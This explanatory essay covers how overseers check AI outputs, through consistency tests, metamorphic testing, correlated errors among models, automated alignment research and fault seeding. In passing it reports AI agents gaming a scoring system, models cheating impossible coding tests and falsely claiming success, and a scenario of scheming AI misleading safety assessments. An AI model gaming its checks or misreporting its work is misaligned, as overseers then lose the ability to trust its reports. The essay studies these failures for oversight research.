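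The chess engine usually rated equivalent boards consistently. In 200,000 random positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. But in one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to checkmate, then cut that chance to 0% once Black had played it. A search designed to find contradictions turned up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling, so the measured rate depends partly on how hard the overseer looks.

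The method also works where experts disagree about the right answer. Judges may differ on who deserves bail, but a worse criminal record shouldn't improve a suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical one with a worse record.

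Fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily fix others. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of pairs. When Fluri and colleagues told it to write out the opposite question and answer both together, that share fell to 2.9%. But rewording then moved the forecast by more than 20 points on 17.3% of questions, up from 12.5%. The researchers call this a small bit of evidence, and the models are old.

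### Putting a price on a contradiction

Researchers compare different kinds of contradictions by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. In the shop's case, a bet that pays $1 if orders rise costs 60 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if they don't costs 55 cents. Someone who sells both collects $1.15 and pays out exactly $1, whether or not orders rise. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar of bets. Here that is 15 cents on two $1 bets, or 7.5 cents per dollar. They prove that this equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent, which here is 7.5 percentage points off each probability.

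Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return in each of 100 cases. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

That correlation depends heavily on the check. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten checks on two sets of questions and compared the results with each model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The correlations with the Brier score were 0.92 and 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the check on an event and its opposite. They also note that better models may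 simply be better at both consistency and forecasting, without either causing the other.

How the overseer asks the questions also affects how much a model contradicts itself. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. A model that sees the related questions together can make its numbers consistent without knowing any more about the stock, so a check reveals more if the overseer asks each question in a separate conversation. Irrelevant details, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the contradictions worse.

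### Half a million tests of language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Each test compared a model's answers to an original text and a changed version, using one of 36 relations that should hold between them. One relation is that extra spaces shouldn't alter an answer. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a related paper on their testing tool, shows GPT-4o failing this test. When asked which geological features glaciers form, based on a text that didn't say, GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" when the input had extra spaces.

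About 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The researchers inspected a sample by hand and judged about 60% of the violations genuine. (The 2025 paper gives the sample as 937 in one place and 967 in another, with 62% genuine.) The rest were false alarms, often because the change to the input had altered its meaning. One test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" and still required the same answer. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

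The texts came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could also see which errors the relations missed. The table gives rounded shares of all tests.

| | Relation holds | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

In 11% of tests, the model answered the original text correctly but violated the relation on the changed version, a failure that the known answers would not have revealed. If 60% of those violations are genuine, the true figure is closer to 7% of all tests. The original answer was wrong in 37% of tests, including 27% where the relation still held, so checking the relations missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers.

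Stricter relations can remove most of the false alarms. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) start with puzzles already written in formal logic, apply a rule that can't change the meaning, and translate the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and the model should still conclude that Tweety the bird can fly. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, contradicted themselves on 21% to 29% of 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten puzzles. They did worst when the rule replaced meaningful words with abstract symbols or reworded the conclusion.

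An audit of 360 violations found only five false alarms. That count is probably a little low, because an AI model screened the rewordings first and people checked only the 54 it flagged.

### Why consistent errors stay invisible

Zhou and colleagues' method raised almost no false alarms, but it missed many errors. Under their standard prompt, the models gave the same wrong answer to both versions in 14% to 22% of pairs. By their figures, between 50% and 71% of each model's wrong original answers passed the check.

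The arithmetic of the shop's forecast explains why. Suppose the true chance that orders will rise is 30%, and the model overestimates it by an amount *e*. If it reasons the same way about the opposite question, it will underestimate that chance by *e*. The sum is

(0.3 + *e*) + (0.7 − *e*) = 1,

so the check passes whether the error is 1 point or 60. A model that answers 50% to everything passes too. More checks would catch the 50% answers, but not a model with a coherent and mistaken view of the shop's customers. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who never contradicts itself.

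A model can contradict itself more often even as its accuracy improves. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 62% to 72%, but its contradictions also rose, from 21% to 29% of pairs. The share of pairs in which it gave the same wrong answer twice fell from 29% to 14%. The model had replaced many consistent errors with a mix of right answers and contradictions, so an overseer who counted only contradictions would have recorded the improvement as a decline.

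### Training models to agree with themselves

If contradictions are easy to detect, developers can also train models to avoid them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they should, because current training mostly judges each answer separately. The most direct evidence suggests that training for consistency doesn't by itself make answers more accurate.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast groups of related questions. They then trained a smaller model to read each group's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revise the numbers. Training rewarded accuracy, consistency, and staying close to the original forecasts. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives. In the table, negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts, and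 the last column covers sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| No access to related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Smallest numerical correction, no training | −2.8% | −100% |
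| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The reward for consistency made the forecasts much more consistent but no more accurate. The difference in Brier score between the first two rows is well within the noise. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the original reasoning, which gave the smaller model evidence about which forecast to trust. Without that evidence, a correction is partly a guess. If a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, changing both to 45% removes the contradiction but makes the first forecast worse if 40% was right.

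An overseer who ranked the six methods only by how few contradictions they produced would rank the last two highest, including the one that made the forecasts less accurate. This resembles the shortcuts in the train puzzles, where models learned to satisfy the check without doing what it was meant to test. Paleka and colleagues raise the same concern about training on consistency. When they adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy one check, it became more consistent on that check, but its accuracy and its results on other checks did not reliably improve.

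Results from other tasks are more encouraging, but the gains are small. *ConsistRM* (2026) used consistency to train models that judge other models' answers, and reports improvements of 1.3 and 1.6 points for two of them. A variant that rewarded the model's confidence in its own wording did worse because the model became more confident in its errors.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model wrote several solutions to each maths problem and then trained on those whose answer matched a target. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 1.5 points when the target was its own most common answer, by 4.5 when it was the consensus of other models, and by 5.5 when it was the correct answer. Each result comes from a single training run. The paper's explanation is that a model's most common answer repeats its systematic errors, while other models don't share all of them.

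### When a second opinion helps

Software testers call a second, separately written program a pseudo-oracle if they use its output to check the first. The shop could have another model write the discount function from the same policy, then compare the two on a million random baskets. A person would only have to check baskets where the totals differ, such as $116 and $108 for the $80 and $40 items, and nobody would need to work out the right prices in advance. But if both models misread the policy in the same way, the functions will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

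The value of a second opinion depends on how much the two checkers' errors overlap. Suppose each checker misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If 15% get past both, the second checker catches only a quarter of what the first missed.

| Out of 1,000 faults | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| The first checker misses | 200 | 200 |
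| Both miss | 40 | 150 |
| The second catches, of those the first missed | 160 | 50 |
| The checkers disagree on | 320 | 100 |

The last row can mislead anyone who takes agreement as a sign of quality, because the overlapping pair disagrees less than a third as often and so looks more reliable.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

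Programmers who never talk to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose 80% of faults are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while 20% are hard and each checker misses 80% of those. Each checker then misses 20% overall, as before. Even if the checkers' errors are independent within each group, both miss

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%,

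instead of 4%. The second opinion also makes the remaining misses more lopsided. Hard faults are 80% of what one checker misses and 98% of what both miss. Adding a similar checker therefore clears out the remaining easy faults and leaves most of the hard ones.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models have much in common because they train on much of the same text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure discounts agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

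In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

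Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend. If a benchmark lists the wrong answer to a question, every model that gets it right appears to have made the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Faulty keys wouldn't explain why judges favour similar models, though.

In a benchmark cited in Lbath and colleagues' review of AI bug-hunting, three AI-written versions of a program gave only 43% of the gain that independent versions would have given. If each version were wrong 20% of the time and the majority decided, three independent versions would produce a wrong result 10.4% of the time, a gain of 9.6 points. With only 43% of that gain, the majority would still be wrong about 15.9% of the time.

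That is still better than one version, and *LLMs as a Jury* also suggests that different models catch errors a single model would repeat. But a third or fourth model with the same instructions may add little. The shop might do better to give the second model different evidence, such as last year's receipts instead of the written policy. If the first model misread the policy, the two models would then disagree about the $80 and $40 basket, unless the old receipts contain the same mistake.

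## Research and other work that has no ready check

The shop could compare two discount functions because both return prices, but much research produces nothing a program could compare. For example, experts who read a proposal for a year-long study of whether AI systems lie may disagree about whether it would be an excellent use of the year or a waste of it. Two results from August 2026 in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, suggest that AI models are far better at research they can score automatically than at judging research plans.

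### Fixing failures that benchmarks can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to fix ten failures in a small model, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

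The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. On each benchmark, it is

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model is honest 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to full honesty. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by raising one and neglecting the others. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

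The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to try to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A varied set of easy checks produced a broader change in behaviour than a single check.

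For comparison, 28 human researchers with experience of these problems each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem quickly.

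A few agents tried to exploit the scoring. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would produce a higher score.

### Judging proposals before anyone has tried them

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposed research before there are results to score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers rated them. Other models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that a person would score 77%.

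Both percentages measure agreement with researchers, not how often anyone picks the better research. To get the 77%, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher other than the two researchers who had set the label, then checked whether the higher-scoring proposal matched the label. Agreement was 83% on the 50 proposal pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals. Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it may be no better than chance.

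Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better. Both scored near chance, although they are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has too few pairs to reliably rank one model above another.

The benchmark also contains only the clearer comparisons. When researchers first rated the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and kept only the preferences the researchers felt strongly about, which raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale helped bring it to 77%. Because a benchmark needs labels that people agree on, even one designed for hard-to-verify work left out the judgements that were hardest to verify. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered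 opinion.

### Why the contrast is only suggestive

The two experiments differ in more than how easy the work is to verify. Chen and colleagues' agents had many attempts with feedback, while the models in *TASTE* had one attempt and no feedback. People were at a disadvantage in the first experiment because they couldn't test their ideas, but the second favored them because other people's opinions decided the right answer. These differences alone could make AI look strong in the first experiment and weak in the second.

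Fable 5's poor score may also come partly from giving too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do this when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. This fault would be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

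Some of the models' "errors" in *TASTE* may be the experts' mistakes, because the labels record opinions, not experimental results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites work in which judgements of ideas often reversed once someone had carried the ideas out.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some separate support for a verification effect. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing with human researchers' published work in those areas, and finds that the AI proposals fall well short. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, the gap between AI proposals and human papers was smallest in presentation and largest in expected success. Readers can judge presentation immediately, while success depends on work not yet done. The difference could also arise because presentation is easier to learn.

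Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods could support a cleaner test. Models and researchers would both predict which of two methods had scored higher, then judge pairs of proposals whose results nobody can measure. If the models matched the researchers on the scored methods but did worse on the other proposals, ease of verification would be a much stronger explanation.

### When trying is cheaper than judging

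Good judgement matters less if an agent can try everything. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no difference to the results.

Suppose 1% of proposed methods work. A team that tests 150 of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one that does. Someone whose judgement tripled the success rate to 3% would raise that chance to 99%. If tests were so slow that the team could run only five, the chances would be 5% without this judgement and 14% with it. Judgement therefore nearly triples the chance of success when tests are slow, but raises it by only about a quarter when they are quick.

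Chen and colleagues expect slow tests to become a problem. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and observing them reliably could take many such runs. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment research improve more slowly than research on making AI more capable, where feedback is easier to get. New and rare failures are even harder to work on because they have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. If developers give agents the research that can be scored, failures with good benchmarks will shrink fastest, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

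### The argument that safety research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens when AI systems take over most alignment research. In their scenario, each generation of AI helps assess the safety of the next by estimating how likely it is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps assess its successor.

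They argue that the assessments could be badly wrong even if no AI is sabotaging the work. One reason is that it is hard to judge what safe substitutes reveal about dangerous situations. Another is that researchers have to combine many results, which can all be wrong if they share a false assumption. Neither task has clear criteria, and human judgement may be systematically flawed on both.

People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch in research done by AI. One reason is that training an AI for reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. AI systems may also produce more research than people can read carefully.

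Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by trying again. Physicists gave up the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, after experiments and a new theory ruled it out. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The paper makes an argument with limited evidence from current models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. People caught these cases, so the results show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers would miss it.

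A researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute makes a related argument in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, which is that it's often hard to get feedback that is both direct and safe. A developer training an AI to make money could start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and finally let the AI try to raise the value of a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at a greater risk, but even a failure at the last step would probably be survivable. Alignment can't be tested this directly, because nobody could correct the training after a misaligned superintelligence had caused a catastrophe.

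If this difference persists, capabilities research could be automated sooner than alignment research, even if alignment is solvable in principle. According to the note, the argument depends on how much people can learn from today's measurable results about systems more capable than they are, and on how gradually AI improves, because small steps make it more likely that lessons from one system apply to the next. In the comments, a reader argues that progress has been rapid but continuous.

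### The optimistic case

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, accepts much of this but is still hopeful. Leike became nervous in early 2025, when heavily trained models were cheating on tests and lying. Fairly simple changes to training were enough to make later models behave much better. Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Leike calls it very imperfect but the best measure available.

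Leike describes aligning a system much smarter than people as an unsolved problem, but he doesn't think people need to solve it directly. He thinks they need an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand its work because it would be at a human level and working in their own field. The AI could then work out how to align its more capable successors.

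Much of this research already has a score. One common measure is "performance gap recovered", where 1 means a training method does as well as training on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that reached 0.97 on this measure for about $18,000. Where no score exists, Leike suggests writing a list of criteria and refining it until it is hard to exploit. To train research taste, developers could collect examples from researchers, or let models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

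Chen and colleagues' experiments give this plan some support. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the score is weak evidence about failures the audit doesn't cover.

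Leike adds that decisions requiring taste take very little of a researcher's time. If they take 5%, automating everything else could make a researcher up to 20 times as productive. But a decision that takes an afternoon can commit a team to months of work, so its share of a researcher's time understates its importance. Bowkis and colleagues count the choice of research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

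Jacob Pfau, one of their co-authors, objected in a comment on Leike's post that judgement is also spread throughout the work. A model that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and it's impractical to double-check every choice. Leike replied that most of these choices arguably don't matter much, but agreed that getting models to do better on tasks without clear criteria is one of the plan's weakest points.

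The main disagreement is over how well people can oversee the work by reading it. Leike expects researchers to understand the output of a human-level AI well enough to oversee it, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to look right to a competent reader.

### Does practice on checkable work carry over?

Training a model on tasks that can be checked automatically might also improve its work on tasks that can't. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, varying only the amount of checkable work, and have experts grade both on open-ended tasks. None of the studies here does this, so the evidence is indirect.

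Models write well even though no program can verify good prose. Bowkis and colleagues think this is weak evidence of how well they will do research, because people judge writing fairly reliably and can train models directly on those judgements.

Progress on realistic jobs is more encouraging. The Remote Labor Index tests models on projects meant to represent paid remote work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% eight months later. General ability is clearly improving beyond short exercises with definite answers, but the index can't show whether training on checkable tasks caused the gain.

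Other results suggest that the improvement is uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wanted. This is one commentator's assessment, though Mowshowitz adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

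Anthropic also tried to improve its models' judgement directly. Leike reports that its work on overseeing hard tasks without clear criteria made little progress, despite taking up a good part of 2025. The team's best guess is that the tasks it had labels for don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning. If that's right, the lack of progress may reflect the choice of tasks more than the limits of training.

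*The Tasteful Agent* offers a more promising approach. It takes points in long tasks where an AI agent could have gone in different directions, and uses the recorded outcome to label which was better. Training on those choices improved the agent's judgement, which made it more successful at the tasks. So developers can teach judgement when the outcome eventually becomes known. It is still unknown whether this extends to work where the outcome never does.

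### Graders that learn from people

If no check exists, developers can train a model to predict what a check would eventually find. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a grader trained on 700,000 matched pairs of papers, where the paper with more citations was treated as the better one. The grader predicted which paper had more citations better than GPT-5.2 did. A second model, trained to propose research, then produced ideas with higher predicted impact.

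Citations take years to accumulate, so such a grader replaces a slow check with an instant one. But people also cite papers because a topic is fashionable or a dataset is convenient. The grader's reward doesn't separate these reasons from quality, so a model trained on it could raise its score without producing better research, much as the medical models described earlier learned to satisfy a rubric while their answers got worse. The scores are also only predictions, so a higher score doesn't guarantee higher impact.

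Untrained graders have the simpler problem of rating too many proposals favorably. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference, along with the reviewers' soundness scores, and found that current models had a persistent optimism bias when judging the proposals.

When good proposals are rare, a grader that approves too readily will pass mostly bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are sound, and a grader approves 90% of the sound ones and half of the others. It approves 58 proposals, of which 18 are sound. A team that trusted it would use more than two thirds of its experiments to test unsound ideas.

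### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks tend to leave out tasks that are hard to grade. Models are also better at tasks that give clear feedback on progress, partly because such tasks are easy to train on. Benchmark scores will therefore exaggerate how much of a real job AI can do.

Suppose 60% of a job is easy to grade, and AI succeeds at 90% of that work but only 40% of the rest. It can do 70% of the whole job, but it would score 87.5% on a benchmark in which 95% of the tasks are easy to grade. If training then raised its success on the easy-to-grade tasks to 100% and changed nothing else, its benchmark score would rise by 9.5 points, while its success rate on the whole job would rise by only 6.

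Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. Forecasters extend trends in computing power or benchmark results because those are easy to measure, although these measures leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI responds with a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. The ratings are subjective, but the list at least shows which parts of the job a benchmark doesn't cover.

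Building more benchmarks could help or hurt. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants more of them for AI safety because companies already use benchmarks to speed up capabilities research. If agents handle the work that has a score, people can spend their time on threats that nobody has measured and on deciding which scores are worth raising. As with easier crash-finding, that benefit depends on people using the time that way.

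### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematics shows how much a good check can help research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes proof assistants such as Lean as the purest case of trustworthy automated discovery, because a program, not the model, checks whether a proof is valid. An overseer doesn't need to follow the model's reasoning or trust its judgement, and a valid proof is valid no matter how many failed attempts came before it.

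Of the 24 AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The same share described any method for checking that a result was new. The sample is small, and the raters agreed less often about novelty than about which files were available.

Even in mathematics, the check covers only part of what people want to know. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended one. Lean also doesn't check who had the ideas, so it would accept a valid proof that gave no credit to the earlier work behind it.

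Checking whether research credits the earlier work it draws on requires people who know the literature. They can show that the credit is incomplete by finding one missing reference, but no search can prove that nothing is missing.

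## Estimating what oversight has missed

An overseer can't prove that it has found every fault, but it can estimate how many it has missed. Without such an estimate, a list of confirmed findings can't reveal a skew, because each count on it depends on two unknowns:

faults found = faults present × share that the overseer catches.

Skewed and unskewed oversight can produce the same list of found faults. Suppose an overseer has found 90 crash faults and 20 logic faults in a program. If it catches 90% of both kinds, the program had 100 crash faults and about 22 logic faults, and the oversight is not skewed. If it catches 90% of crash faults but only 20% of logic faults, the program had 100 of each, and the overseer missed 80 logic faults.

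### Planting faults

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known faults and count how many the overseer finds. The programmer Harlan Mills developed this technique, called fault seeding, in 1972. If the overseer catches real faults at the same rate as planted ones, then

real faults present ≈ real faults found × (planted faults / planted faults found).

| | Crash faults | Logic faults |
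|---|---|---|
| Planted | 50 | 50 |
| Planted faults found | 45 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Real faults found | 90 | 20 |
| Estimated real faults | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated misses | 10 | 80 |

Fifty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 95% confidence interval for catching 10 out of 50 runs from 10% to 34%, so the program could have from 59 to 200 logic faults. The same calculation gives 93 to 115 crash faults. Even at these extremes, the overseer has missed more logic faults (at least 39) than crash faults (at most 25).

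A bigger danger is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. If the overseer catches 20% of planted logic faults and finds 20 real ones, we would estimate that there are 100 real faults and that it missed 80. But if it catches only 10% of real faults, there are 200 and it missed 180, so the skew is worse than estimated.

Planted faults seem to be easier to find than real ones in practice. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) gives this as the reason that estimates based on seeding have been inaccurate. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) says that people tend to plant simple faults, which may explain why seeding has worked for easy errors and failed for hard ones.

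Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for a total of more than 83 years of computing time. In the three programs that contained both kinds of bug, the fuzzers found 155 of 204 planted bugs and none of the 50 known real ones. Mills's formula would have given an estimate of zero real bugs in these programs. The setup explains part of the gap, because most of the real bugs are hard to detect without a memory sanitizer, and 17 required command-line options that the fuzzers didn't use. But the planted bugs were also easier to reach, since 172 of the 204 were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour.

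The gap was smaller when AI models reviewed chip designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 42 designs with two kinds of bug: real mistakes by AI code generators, and bugs planted through small automatic changes, such as swapping an operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mills's formula would have estimated about 9 missed real bugs, about a third of the actual 28.

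An overseer should also count a planted fault as found only if the reviewer describes it correctly. In Mahmud's main test, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so some of the faulty designs it flagged were lucky guesses.

Researchers now use planted errors to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In 60 real papers, people confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported. If it catches real mistakes at the same rate, those papers contain about 438, and it missed about 175. However, catch rates depend heavily on the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one GPT-5.5 setup caught 22% of one type and 80% of another. Most systems also caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so the estimate depends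 partly on which errors researchers choose to plant.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and suggests using the catch rate for each type to estimate how many real errors of that type exist. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of one type, the true number of real errors is about ten times what they find. Litvak notes that this fails for errors that no reviewer catches. Seven of the 100 escaped every system, and all seven were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If an overseer finds no errors of some type, planted or real, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate.

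### Mutation analysis

Planting faults by hand is slow. Mutation analysis automates it by making one small change to the code at a time and running the existing tests on each altered version, called a mutant. A test that fails "kills" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, which usually means the tests run that code without checking what it does.

Suppose the online shop has corrected its discount function, and its tests run a $50 order and a $150 order but check only that the price is above zero. The tests run every line, so line coverage is 100%. A mutant that charges 80% instead of 90% on large orders still passes, which shows that no test checks the discount rate. Tests that require prices of exactly $50 and $135 would catch it. But they would miss a mutant that also gives the discount on orders of exactly $100, so the tester should add a $100 order.

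This kind of gap is common in tests written by AI. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage close to 100%. The share of mutants (deliberately inserted bugs) that the tests caught varied, and its correlation with coverage was only 0.11. Longer test suites tended to catch a smaller share.

Some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect what the program does. If prices are in whole cents, "more than $100" and "at least $100.01" mean the same thing, so no test can kill that mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) warns that such equivalent mutants significantly bias the results. Mahmud had a similar problem with the chip designs. Six of the original 120 "bugs" turned out to be harmless quirks of the simulator, and they accounted for half of the apparent misses.

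An overseer can draw conclusions about real faults from surviving mutants only by assuming the coupling effect, which is that tests that catch small faults also catch larger ones. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) relies on this assumption to argue that surviving mutants can rank programs by how many defects remain. Setting a budget requires the number of missed faults, which a ranking doesn't give.

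Evidence is mixed on how well mutants predict whether tests will detect real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants along with past fixes of serious faults, and found evidence of coupling between mutants and real faults. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research that found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real-fault detection after accounting for the number of tests.

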